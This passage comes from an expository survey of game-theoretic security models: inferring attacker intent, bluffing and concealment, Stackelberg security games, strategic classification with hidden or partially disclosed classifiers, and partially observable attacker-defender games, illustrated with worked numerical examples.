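The attacker gets 1 from every row (for high activity, 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1), so it has no reason to switch. When the defender flags medium activity, it gains 0.2 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.48 per person from catching attackers and loses 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48 from false alarms. The gain and loss are also equal for high activity. Low activity is so common among ordinary users that flagging it always loses more from false alarms than it gains from catching attackers.

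The example shows two general results of the paper. First, the attacker copies ordinary users, but only over the more rewarding behaviours. Here it chooses medium activity three times as often as high activity, as they do. Second, Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender does equally well in equilibrium if it uses only threshold rules, which flag every behaviour above a certain reward to the attacker. In the example, it flags nothing half the time, only high activity a quarter of the time, and both medium and high activity the remaining quarter. With 20 possible behaviours, using only threshold rules cuts the number of classifiers to consider from 1,048,576 to 21.

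When the share of attackers in the example rises from a fifth to a quarter, the defender's flagging probabilities stay the same. The attackers become more cautious, choosing high activity 15% of the time and low activity 40% of the time. If the defender could tell who was an attacker, it would flag every one of them, and the attacker's best payoff would fall from 1 to −1.

In the model, attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues say this suits malicious apps, which earn money before anyone removes them, but not spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. Both players know all the payoffs, and the only uncertainty is whether the strategic player is present. Dritsoula and colleagues say that a second type of strategic attacker would change the game significantly, because a single payoff table could no longer describe it.

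### Watching an attacker who knows it

A defender can try to work out an attacker's aim from what the attacker does before it strikes, but an attacker who expects this can behave misleadingly.

In the example with two types, the attacker now scouts one of the two sites in view of the defender before it attacks. Scouting the site it does not want lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2. If the defender always guards the scouted site, both types scout the site they do not want, and the defender loses 1.5 on average, three times what it would lose by ignoring the scouting and guarding A.

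In equilibrium, attackers who want B scout B. Those who want A scout A half the time and bluff by scouting B the other half. When the defender sees scouting at B, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the attacker wants A:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

At this belief, both targets are equally good to guard, and the defender guards A nine times in ten. A bluff succeeds one time in ten, so its expected gain is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which equals its cost. The defender still loses 1/2 on average, so it gains nothing from watching. Watching would help only if bluffing cost more than 2, the most that an attacker who wants A could gain from a bluff.

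Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to longer interactions. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act so as to collect reward. *Inverse* reinforcement learning runs the other way, inferring what someone wants from how they act, and it normally assumes that the person pursues their aim without regard to being watched. An earlier cooperative version has the person help the learner. In the non-cooperative version the two are opponents in a zero-sum game:

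1. Chance draws a starting state and an intent θ from a prior that is common knowledge. Both players see the state, but only the attacker sees θ.
2. Both act at the same time. The attacker receives a reward that depends on the state, the actions and θ, and the defender loses the same amount.
3. Both see the actions and the new state, and play continues from there. Neither sees the rewards, which would give the intent away.

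The value of the game when the state is s and the belief about the intent is b satisfies

v(s, b) = max min [ expected reward now + γ × expected v(s′, b′) ],

with the maximum over the attacker's strategies and the minimum over the defender's. The number γ, below 1, discounts the future, and s′ and b′ are the next state and belief. An action affects the attacker twice, through the reward now and through what it reveals, so the formula weighs the gain from going straight for the aim against the cost of exposing it.

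The defender cannot use this formula directly. To update its belief by Bayes' rule, it must know how likely each type of attacker was to take the action it saw, which requires knowing the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with an auxiliary game, in which the attacker picks its intent θ instead of having it drawn by chance, and receives a bonus ζ(θ) that depends on its pick. The defender tracks one number ζ for each possible intent instead of a belief, and can update these numbers from the actions and states it observes. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the strategy the defender finds this way is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

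They tested the method on randomly generated attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take through a network. The graphs had 6 to 10 nodes, each step had its own probability of success, and the defender could block steps at a cost. The comparison was with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the players' rewards from past equilibrium play and then treats the estimates as fixed. Attackers earned less against the new method. Zhang and colleagues believe this is because an attacker can deceive only for so long before it has to go for its real objective. (How long it pays to conceal an aim over many rounds depends on what each round reveals.)

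That is encouraging, but the older method was a weak baseline here. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that learning from past play is useful only if the attacker's goals stay the same, and they designed their method for cases where those goals change. The largest graph had just 64 states, and they assumed that the defender's model of the possible intents was correct.

An attacker may also want to hide something other than its goal. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, consider an attacker whose goal everyone knows but whose mental map of the terrain is private. The attacker crosses a grid towards the goal, and its map divides the grid into regions, some fine and some coarse. In every cell of a region, it has to use the same probabilities for moving up, down, left and right. A coarse region near the goal is therefore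 a weakness. If the defender puts a barrier there, the attacker cannot steer round it cell by cell and has to move partly at random until it gets past.

The defender watches the attacker's path up to a set time and then places one barrier. In the main example, one type of attacker has a coarse map near the goal and the other has a coarse map near the start. Each possible barrier works well against only one type, so the attacker can benefit from taking a worse route that resembles the other type's.

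Guan and colleagues compute a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs at every point, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The model does not reward the attacker for confusing the defender, so the attacker conceals its map only when doing so gets it to the goal on better terms. In their simulations, the attacker randomised its route and did better than one that took the best direct route and gave away its map. The defender still knew the full list of possible maps and their probabilities.

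### Predicting a rival in the fog

These models give the best inference under ideal conditions. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) uses a foraging game to test a separate question, whether a trained system gains anything from guessing its opponent's aim. Two agents race for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each sees only the cells within a radius of 2 (thick fog) or 5 (thin fog), and cannot see through walls. One map has seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and the other has five close together in the centre. The maps are symmetric, so equally good players would average 3.5 pieces each on the first map and 2.5 on the second.

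The baseline agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each possible move will bring. The other agent has the same network with one extra input, a heat map showing where the opponent is probably heading. A second network produces this map from the agent's recent observations. To train it, Petran and Edelkamp labelled each moment in finished games with the food the opponent went on to reach. The heat map represents a belief about the opponent's goal, separate from the agent's beliefs about hidden states such as the opponent's position.

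Both agents trained against a "greedy" opponent, which goes for the nearest food unless it estimates that the agent is closer. They also faced two opponents they had not trained against, a "simple" one that picks food at random and a "tracker" that sees the whole map and tries to take the food nearest to the agent. The table shows pieces of food per game on the scattered map, for the training setting in which both agents learned reliably. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heat map after training.

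| Opponent | Fog | Lead over baseline | Lead with heat map blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predicting the opponent's destination helped against the two foragers but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a tracker pursues the agent itself, so the agent has little to infer. Prediction also made little difference on the crowded map when training went well, at most 0.23 pieces. An agent that loses a race there can turn to other food nearby, so knowing who will win seldom matters.

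In a second training setting, agents learned from the reward of one step at a time. The baseline often trained badly there, and the leads over it were larger, up to 1.50 pieces. Much of this lead remained when the heat map was blanked. Against the greedy opponent on the crowded map in thick fog, for example, the lead was 0.57 with the heat map and 0.53 without it. So most of the benefit there came from steadier training rather than from knowing the opponent's aim during play. A simpler source of information could also provide much of the benefit. Switching on a built-in estimate of where the food and the opponent were cut the average lead against the greedy opponent on the scattered map from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, though only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

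With three training runs per setting, some of these differences are within the noise. The lead of 0.31 over the baseline against the simple opponent has a standard deviation of 0.31. Blanking the heat map also gives the network an input unlike any in its training data, which may itself hurt performance. More important here, all three opponents follow fixed rules and none tries to hide where it is going, so the experiment does not test how the heat map would perform against a bluff.

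### When the attacker has to guess

Sometimes the defender knows what a target is worth and the attacker does not. For example, a company knows which of its servers holds valuable data, while an intruder may have only a few hints. *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) models this with two targets, a and b. Attacking target b brings a known payoff of γR, where γ is between 0 and 1. Attacking target a brings R with probability p and otherwise nothing. The defender knows p. The attacker has only a commonly known prior over p and a single sample from target a, which is either a success or a failure. The defender does not see the sample. Both players then choose a target at the same time, and if they choose the same one, the attacker loses c to the defender.

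Let R = 1, γ = 1/2 and c = 0.1, and suppose the attacker starts out thinking every value of p equally likely. After a success it expects a to pay 2/3, and after a failure 1/3. In equilibrium it attacks a after a success and b after a failure, and the defender guards a whenever p is above 1/2. The attacker's average payoff can then be compared with what it would get with more or less information:

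| What the attacker knows about target a | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Only the prior | 0.450 |
| One sample | 0.508 |
| The exact value of p | 0.530 |

One sample gives the attacker almost three quarters of the benefit of knowing p exactly. Knowing p helps the defender predict which target the attacker will choose, because a high p means that the attacker has probably seen a success and is on its way to a. The defender has no direct reason to prefer guarding the more valuable target, since catching the attacker is worth 0.1 at either one. If the defender did not know p either, the attacker would get 0.533.

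Evidence that a is the better target can even lead an attacker to choose b. Suppose the attacker has a lot of prior evidence, expects a to be worth 0.53, and is 90% sure that p is above 1/2. Against a defender who guards the better target, a yields 0.53 − 0.09 = 0.44 and b yields 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, so the attacker should choose b. Miehling and colleagues identify a range of priors for which this happens.

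### Whose prior?

All of this work except the foraging experiment assumes that both sides share a prior. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues) calls this assumption unrealistic in security, where opponents try to conceal what they know and want.

The scouting game shows how much the outcome can depend on a shared prior. Attackers who wanted A bluffed half the time because they knew that the defender considered both types equally likely. Suppose the defender actually thinks that 40% of attackers want A, but is right about how often those attackers bluff. When it sees scouting at B, it believes with probability 0.25 that the attacker wants A, so it guards B and every bluff succeeds. If it thinks that 70% want A, that probability is 0.54, so it guards A and every bluff fails. The attacker's best strategy therefore depends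 on the defender's estimate, which the attacker cannot see.

Adversarial risk analysis, the alternative that Rios Insua and colleagues propose, gives up on finding an equilibrium and advises one side only. The defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event and forecasts it:

1. It describes the attacker's problem as the attacker would see it, with the available attacks, their possible results and the information the attacker has.
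2. It does not know the attacker's utilities (how much the attacker values each result) or the attacker's probabilities for those results, so it puts a probability distribution over both.
3. It draws one set of utilities and probabilities from this distribution and works out the best attack for an attacker who has them.
4. It repeats this many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose attack a against defence d is the forecast p(a | d).
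5. It picks the defence with the highest expected utility, averaging over attacks according to the forecast.

The attacker does not have to know about any of this or agree with it. If the attacker can see the defence before it acts, as in a white-box attack, these steps are enough. The defender still has to judge what the attacker wants, but not what the attacker expects the defender to do.

If the attacker cannot see the defence, its best attack depends on its beliefs about the defence, and the defender needs a distribution over those too. Take the two-target game with a defender who stands to lose 2 at A and 1 at B. It thinks the attacker values B at 1 and values A at anything from 0 to 4, all equally likely. An attacker who values A at v and believes that the guard is at A with probability q attacks A if v(1 − q) is greater than q. The forecast is then:

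| Attacker's belief that A is guarded (q) | Forecast share of attacks on A | Best choice for the defender | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 75% | Guard A | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 50% | Guard A | 0.50 |
| 4/5 | 0% | Guard B | 0 |

The defender's best choice switches when q passes about 0.73. To estimate q, the defender could consider how the attacker would analyse the defender's problem. An attacker who expected the defender to reason as in the first row would conclude that the guard is at A, and would attack B. A defender who anticipated this would guard B, and an attacker who anticipated that would attack A. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge this recursion and suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information to use. At that level they suggest a non-informative distribution, which favours no possibility in particular.

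This is the regress that Harsanyi's common prior was meant to remove. Adversarial risk analysis instead stops it at some depth, and in the example that depth determines which target the defender guards. But the method's guesses are explicit, so a defender can vary them and see whether the recommended defence changes. If the recommendation stays the same, as it does between the first two rows of the table, the exact guess doesn't matter. If it changes, the defender has learned that the guess matters but needs evidence about real attackers to settle it.

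Acting on the forecast can also make the defender predictable. A defender who maximises expected utility can always do so with a single fixed action, and has no reason to randomise unless two actions are tied. An attacker who guesses or discovers this action can exploit it, as one could when the defender always guarded A in the original game. The defender can include well-informed attackers in its distribution, but it then has to decide how common they are.

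A more cautious defender can limit the damage from the worst type of attacker without using a prior. If one type wants only A and the other wants only B, guarding A with probability 2/3 holds both to an average gain of 2/3. The defender then loses 1/6 more on average than it would by always guarding A if the two types are equally common, but if every attacker wants B, it loses 2/3 instead of 1.

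## Should the defender let the attacker see its strategy?

In the last example, the defender's best choice depended on how likely the attacker thought it was that A was guarded. A defender can end this guesswork through commitment, which means fixing its strategy first and letting the attacker see it. The game is then a Stackelberg game, with the defender as the *leader* and the attacker as the *follower*. Whether commitment helps the defender depends partly on exactly what the attacker sees.

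### The probabilities and the draw

In the original two-target game, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If the defender and attacker move at the same time, the defender guards A with probability 2/3. An attacker could learn this probability or where the guard is standing today.

| Who sees what | Defender's best strategy | Attacker's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker sees the guarding probabilities | Guard A two times in three | 2/3 |
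| The attacker sees where the guard stands | Always guard A | 1 |
| The defender sees the attack first | Guard the target under attack | 0 |

The first row gives the same result as simultaneous play, so revealing the probabilities does not hurt the defender. At these probabilities, both targets are worth the same to the attacker, so it gains nothing from knowing them. The same is true in every finite two-player zero-sum game, because the defender's optimal mixed strategy already minimises the attacker's gain from its best response.

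This guarantee holds only for an optimal strategy. If the defender tosses a fair coin instead, an attacker who knows about the coin gains 1, while one who plays its equilibrium strategy gains only 2/3. A defender who isn't sure that its probabilities are optimal therefore has a reason to keep them secret.

Randomising doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees which action the defender has drawn. The defender's result is then an average of the results of its fixed actions, and an average can't be better than the best of them. This is why a defender whose guard is visible should always guard A. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same argument for a defender who places sensors in a network.

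Most models of physical security assume that the attacker sees only the probabilities with which the defender chooses each deployment. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), this is because an attacker can watch the patrols for a while but has to plan the attack before the defender randomly chooses the day's deployment. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) objects that an attacker may also see part of that day's deployment.

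A leak is easy to add to the two-target game. Let the attacker see the guard with probability λ and otherwise know only the probabilities. If the defender guards A with probability p, where p is at least 2/3, the attacker gains on average

λ(2 − p) + (1 − λ)p.

When λ is below 1/2, the defender should keep p at 2/3, and the attacker gains 2/3 × (1 + λ). A leak one time in four raises the gain from 0.67 to 0.83. When λ is above 1/2, the defender should stop randomising and always guard A, and the gain stays at 1. In larger games, leaks also make the defender's problem harder to solve. *Security Games with Information Leakage* proves that a key step of the usual method becomes NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is known for it.

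Hiding which strategy the defender has drawn can also make the attacker's best response harder to compute. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection*, an intruder who sees the sensors can find the safest route with a standard shortest-path algorithm. Finding the best route is NP-hard for an intruder who knows only the probability of each sensor layout, partly because the route that is best on average may not be the best against any single layout. On small networks, an intruder who considered only routes that were best against at least one layout found the best route on average in 53.8% of cases. A better method of proposing routes found it in 99.2% of cases, so the difficulty offers little protection on networks of that size.

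### When interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, commitment gains the defender nothing. If the players' interests partly coincide, it can gain a lot. In this game, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader picks top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

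If both choose at once, the leader picks top, because top gives it 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks left, so the leader gets 2.

Now let the leader commit to top with probability x, in view of the follower. To find the best x, take each of the follower's possible responses in turn:

1. The follower gets x from left and 2(1 − x) from right. It is willing to pick left if x is at least 2/3. The leader then gets 1 + x, which is at most 2.
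2. The follower is willing to pick right if x is at most 2/3. The leader then gets 3 + x, which is at most 11/3.

The leader should commit to x = 2/3, which gives it a payoff of 11/3. The same procedure works for any two-player game whose actions can be listed, by solving a linear program (a standard optimisation problem) for each of the follower's possible responses.

At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 11/3 only if the follower breaks the tie in its favour. An equilibrium with this assumption is called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. If the follower broke the tie the other way, the leader would get 5/3. It could instead commit to x = 0.66 and get 3.66, but it could always do slightly better by moving closer to 2/3, so it would have no best strategy.

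Commitment works here because it stops the leader from doing what it would later prefer. Once the follower has settled on right, the leader would rather play top every time and get 4. A follower who suspects this will pick left, so the leader has to make its commitment believable. In security, the usual argument is that the defender can do this through reputation. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who chooses a course of action every day can become known for a particular mixed strategy, if attackers watch for long enough before they act.

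If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in simultaneous play, because it can announce its Nash strategy. The leader's commitment may help or hurt the follower. In the example, the follower gets 1 in simultaneous play and 2/3 under the leader's best commitment, but it would get 2 if the leader committed to bottom.

Commitment also requires less shared knowledge. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a follower who sees the leader's strategy doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs. In simultaneous play, the follower would need them to predict what the leader will do. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs in both cases.

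### Guards whom nobody may be watching

Korzhyk and colleagues study *security games*, in which a defender assigns patrols or other resources to targets and an attacker picks one target. If the attacked target is guarded, the defender does better and the attacker does worse than if it is unguarded, but their payoffs need not add up to zero. Los Angeles International Airport used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used one to assign marshals to flights. In both models, the attacker studies the defender's strategy before attacking. A real attacker may not bother to, or may be unable to, for example when the officers are in plain clothes. The defender then has to choose between the Stackelberg strategy and the Nash strategy without knowing whether the attacker observes its strategy.

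For many security games, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the choice doesn't matter. If the defender is always free to cover fewer targets than a patrol could, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The proof has two steps:

1. In simultaneous play, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that hold the attacker's best possible gain to a minimum. This is true even though the payoffs are not opposed.
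2. Suppose a committed defender left the attacker with more than this minimum. It could then guard all of the attacker's favourite targets a little more, while keeping them the favourites. Since the attack will come at one of them, the defender would be better off. An optimal commitment must therefore also hold the attacker to the minimum.

The airport problem meets the condition because each unit covers one target, but the air marshals' problem does not because marshals have to fly complete tours.

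One of their examples shows what can happen without the condition. A patrol has to cover targets 1 and 2 together, and the defender would much rather the attacker chose target 1. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers the pair only half the time, which makes target 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender always covers the pair in equilibrium, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. Such cases seem to be rare, since in Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments on games without the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was nearly always also a Nash strategy.

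It often wasn't when the attacker could hit several targets at once. In the following example of theirs, the defender can guard one target and the attacker hits two:

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10 / −11 | 1 / 3 |
| 2 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender even if a guard is there, so a guard there is useful mainly as a deterrent, which works only if the attacker knows about it. If the attacker sees the defender's strategy, the defender guards target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Each target is then worth 5/3 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5. If the attacker doesn't see the strategy, the defender has no reason to guard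 target 1 and splits its time between 2 and 3. The attacker then always hits target 1 along with one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5.

Using the deterrent strategy against an attacker who isn't watching raises the defender's loss only slightly, from 12.5 to 12.8. If the attacker is watching, the defender loses 12.5 with the other strategy but only 5 with the deterrent one. The deterrent strategy is therefore better here when the chance that the attacker is watching exceeds about 4%.

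Attackers may also watch for only a short time. In the two-target game, this doesn't matter to a defender who plays its optimal mixed strategy, since there is nothing to exploit however long the attacker watches. It does matter in the game with left and right. Suppose the follower starts out thinking every value of x equally likely and sees three rounds before it chooses. By Bayes' rule, it then picks left only if it saw top all three times, which happens with probability x³. The leader's average payoff is

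1 + x + 2(1 − x³).

At x = 2/3 the leader's payoff is 3.07, well below the 11/3 it would get from a fully informed follower. The leader does best at x = 0.41, with a payoff of 3.27. It has to play bottom more often than before, so that even a short glimpse will convince the follower. These numbers depend on the follower's starting belief, which the leader may not know.

### Publishing a classifier

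In machine learning, the leader is whoever trains the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer described this in 2011 as a Stackelberg prediction game, in which the learner commits to a model and an opponent who knows the model then changes the inputs. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues applied the same order of moves to people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan, and their version became the standard model of strategic classification.

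*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a lender that publishes a classifier f. An applicant with features x can change them to u at a cost c(x, u). Approval is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant whom the lender would reject changes their features if the cheapest way to gain approval costs less than 2. The lender knows this and chooses f to minimise its error after everyone has responded.

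Suppose applicants with an initial score of at least 0 will repay, raising a score by one point costs 1, and applicants will spend up to 2 to be approved. If the lender approves everyone who reaches 0, applicants with initial scores down to −2 will get in. If it sets the threshold at 2 instead, those who will repay raise their scores to 2 where necessary, and the others find it too expensive. The lender then makes no errors, but many good applicants have to pay for a change that makes them no more creditworthy.

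Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret and applicants estimate it from what happened to people they know. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the results are:

| Applicants' estimate | Good applicants whom the lender rejects | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (correct) | None | 0% |
| 2.2 | Those between 0 and 0.2, who give up | 8% |
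| 1.8 | All those between 0 and 2, who stop short | 48% |

Underestimating the threshold slightly is far worse than overestimating it by the same amount. Only 1.3% of applicants start out between the estimated threshold of 1.8 and the real one of 2. But nearly everyone who tries to qualify raises their score just enough to pass the estimated threshold, so they end up in that range too.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the extra error that comes from hiding the classifier:

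price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f̂ is the applicants' estimate, and err(f, f̂) is the lender's error when it uses f and they respond to f̂. In the bottom row of the table, the price is 0.48.

To find out when the price is positive, they look at the set E of applicants whose result depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂. Everyone in E would get approval if they knew f, and faces rejection because they don't. Rejecting the good applicants in E adds to the lender's error, and rejecting the bad ones reduces it. The bad ones are all people whom an open lender would have approved by mistake, so their share of the population can't exceed err(f, f). The price of opacity is the share of good applicants in E minus the share of bad ones, which gives

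price of opacity ≥ P(E) − 2 × err(f, f).

Hiding the classifier therefore raises error whenever the share of applicants in E is more than twice the share that an open lender would misjudge. If an open lender misjudges 5% of applicants, hiding the classifier raises error when more than 10% are in E. Hiding it can also raise error when E is smaller, and in some cases it lowers error.

Ghalme and colleagues call the lender in this comparison optimistic, meaning that it hides the classifier but designs it as if everyone knew it. If the lender knew that applicants believed the threshold was 1.8, it could lower the real threshold to 1.8 and cut its error from 48% to 8%. The price of opacity therefore measures the extra error from hiding a classifier without knowing what people will believe about it, not the difference in error between the best hidden policy and the best open one.

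Ghalme and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much the error rate rises when applicants can't see the decision rule and each learn from m earlier decisions instead. In the first, with normally distributed scores, the increase was about 0.5 for small m and levelled off at about 0.3 from m = 100, when the applicants' estimates of the rule were nearly perfect. In the second, with 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, the increase was about 9 percentage points for small m and still about 4 points at m = 4,096. For small m, the lender wrongly rejected about half of the good applicants whom it would have approved if they had known the rule. Applicants with few contacts were harmed most, since they had fewer decisions to learn from.

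The loan experiment shows what would happen if applicants behaved as the theory assumes. The loan records are real, but Ghalme and colleagues simulated how applicants would change them, and they treated the platform's own risk scores as the truth about who was a good borrower.

### Telling part of the truth

A lender can also reveal partial information about its classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), it can release a list of possible classifiers that must include the real one. A lender who says that it ignores collateral, for example, rules out every classifier that uses collateral. Applicants start with a shared prior over classifiers and drop those that are not on the list. Approval is worth 1 and rejection 0, so they weigh the probability of approval against the cost of changing.

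One of their cases has two equally common types of applicant, a bad type with a score of 0 and a good type with a score of 0.4. The real threshold is 0.5. Applicants think it is 0.1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.1 and 0.7 with probability 0.7.

| What the lender reveals | Bad applicant | Good applicant | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7, approved | Moves to 0.7, approved | 50% |
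| The threshold | Moves to 0.5, approved | Moves to 0.5, approved | 50% |
| "It is 0.1 or 0.5" | Moves to 0.1, rejected | Moves to 0.5, approved | 100% |

After the partial disclosure, both applicants believe the threshold is 0.1 with probability 2/3. The bad applicant can get a 2/3 chance of approval at a cost of 0.1. Guaranteeing approval would cost another 0.4, so it accepts the 2/3 chance. The good applicant already passes if the threshold is 0.1 and can guarantee approval at a cost of only 0.1.

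Another of their examples is less clear. Accuracy is 55% when the lender reveals its threshold and 100% when it releases a list of two thresholds. But applicants already considered only those two possible, so they learned nothing from the list, and the example shows an advantage of silence over full disclosure.

For applicants with a single score and a cost equal to the distance they move it, Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure produces the fewest wrongful rejections of any policy, and that silence never produces more wrongful approvals than full disclosure. The better policy overall depends on how much the lender minds each kind of error. Finding the best list is NP-hard for arbitrary priors.

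Applicants in this model believe the list and don't ask why the lender chose it. Someone who knew that a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would say "0.1 or 0.5" could work out the threshold from the statement, and the advantage would disappear. An attacker who makes a living from getting past such systems seems more likely than a loan applicant to ask why the lender chose that list.

### From applicants to attackers

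The main argument for openness in strategic classification does not carry over to hostile attackers. Hiding the classifier hurts the lender because good applicants misjudge what they have to do. But if only attackers change their behaviour based on what they believe about the classifier, then E contains only attackers whom an open defender would have let through. The price of opacity becomes −P(E), so an attacker's mistakes can only help the defender. In many real systems, some honest users adapt too. For example, a company whose newsletters keep ending up in the spam folder would like to know the filter's rules and will change its messages to fit them.

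The result that an optimal mixed strategy can safely be public also holds in adversarial classification. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extend Dritsoula and colleagues' model to several types of attacker whose aims the defender doesn't know. The game is not zero-sum, because the defender also loses from false alarms. But the attacker's choice doesn't affect that loss, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing how the attacker behaves. The defender's equilibrium and Stackelberg strategies therefore both minimise its worst-case loss.

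In the earlier example with three levels of activity, the defender randomised among three threshold rules. The example shows how much of the benefit depends on hiding which rule was drawn.

| What the attacker sees | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average loss per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the probabilities | 1 | 0.40 |
| The rule in force today | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| One fixed rule, which the defender chose knowing that it would be visible | 2 | 0.56 |

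The best fixed rule flags only high activity. Even with this rule, the defender loses 40% more than it would if it randomised and the attacker knew the probabilities but not the outcome.

An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so it is a fixed action, like a guard who always stands at A. An attacker with white-box access sees that action, so the result that the defender loses nothing by publishing doesn't apply. A defender could randomise among several classifiers and keep the draw secret, but it would also have to find the right probabilities, and Dalvi and colleagues could not compute an equilibrium even for their simple spam filter. Publishing probabilities that are not optimal can hurt the defender, as with the fair coin.

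Secrecy may not last either. Hardt and colleagues warned that details of a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. In the price-of-opacity setting, partial learning is a problem for the lender because good applicants narrowly miss the threshold. A hostile attacker who narrowly misses has failed, but if it can try again, it learns something about the classifier from each failure.

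## How do players act when they see only part of the state?

An attacker who keeps trying plays a longer game, in which the situation changes with each move. For example, an intruder may control three of a company's servers, or none. The defender has to decide whether to shut something down without knowing which, and has only a stream of alerts to go on, many of them false.

The standard model for this is a *partially observable stochastic game*. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) applies it to an attacker and a defender on a company network:

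| Part of the game | Example |
| --- | --- |
| States | Which devices the attacker controls |
| Actions | The attacker tries to take over a device; the defender cleans one |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Observations | What each side sees at each step, and how likely it is to see it |
| Rewards | What the attacker gains at each step, and the defender loses |

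At every step, both players act, the state changes, and each player receives its own observation. A strategy can use everything the player has done and seen so far. Types are also hidden, but chance draws each type once and it stays fixed, while the state keeps changing, partly because of what the players do.

### Reading an alert

Suppose an attacker is present with probability 0.1. If it is present, it triggers an alert in a given hour with probability 0.5. False alarms occur independently with probability 0.2. With an attacker in the network, the hour passes without an alert only if neither source produces one, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An alert therefore has probability 0.6 with an attacker and 0.2 without one. Overall,

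P(alert) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24,

and by Bayes' rule,

P(attacker | alert) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

Even after an alert, the attacker is three times as likely to be absent as present. An hour without an alert instead lowers the belief to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05. If the attacker stays in the network and behaves the same way every hour, a second consecutive alert raises the belief to 0.5 and a third to 0.75. The defender can forget the individual alerts after updating its belief, because the belief contains all the information from them about the state.

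The 0.5 in this calculation depends partly on the attacker's behavior. An attacker who stays inactive half the time triggers an alert with probability 0.25, and the same alert raises the defender's belief to only 0.18. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) makes the same point about an adversary who alters what a learning system observes. The usual single-player model has fixed observation probabilities, so it cannot represent an adversary whose strategy changes them.

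### Beliefs about beliefs

Now suppose the attacker cannot see the alerts. After an hour in the network, it knows that the defender's belief is 0.25 with probability 0.6 and 0.05 with probability 0.4, and its best move may depend on which belief the defender holds. To interpret the next alert, the defender has to predict that move, so it needs to know what the attacker thinks the defender believes. This is Harsanyi's regress again, and every new observation adds to it.

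Hespanha and Garagić write in *Sensor-Reveal Games* that games in which players see only part of the state are hard to solve because each player has to consider every strategy the other might have and everything the other might have observed or might still observe. Dynamic programming, the usual method for long problems, works backwards from the value of each later situation, but here the players have no shared description of the situation to attach a value to.

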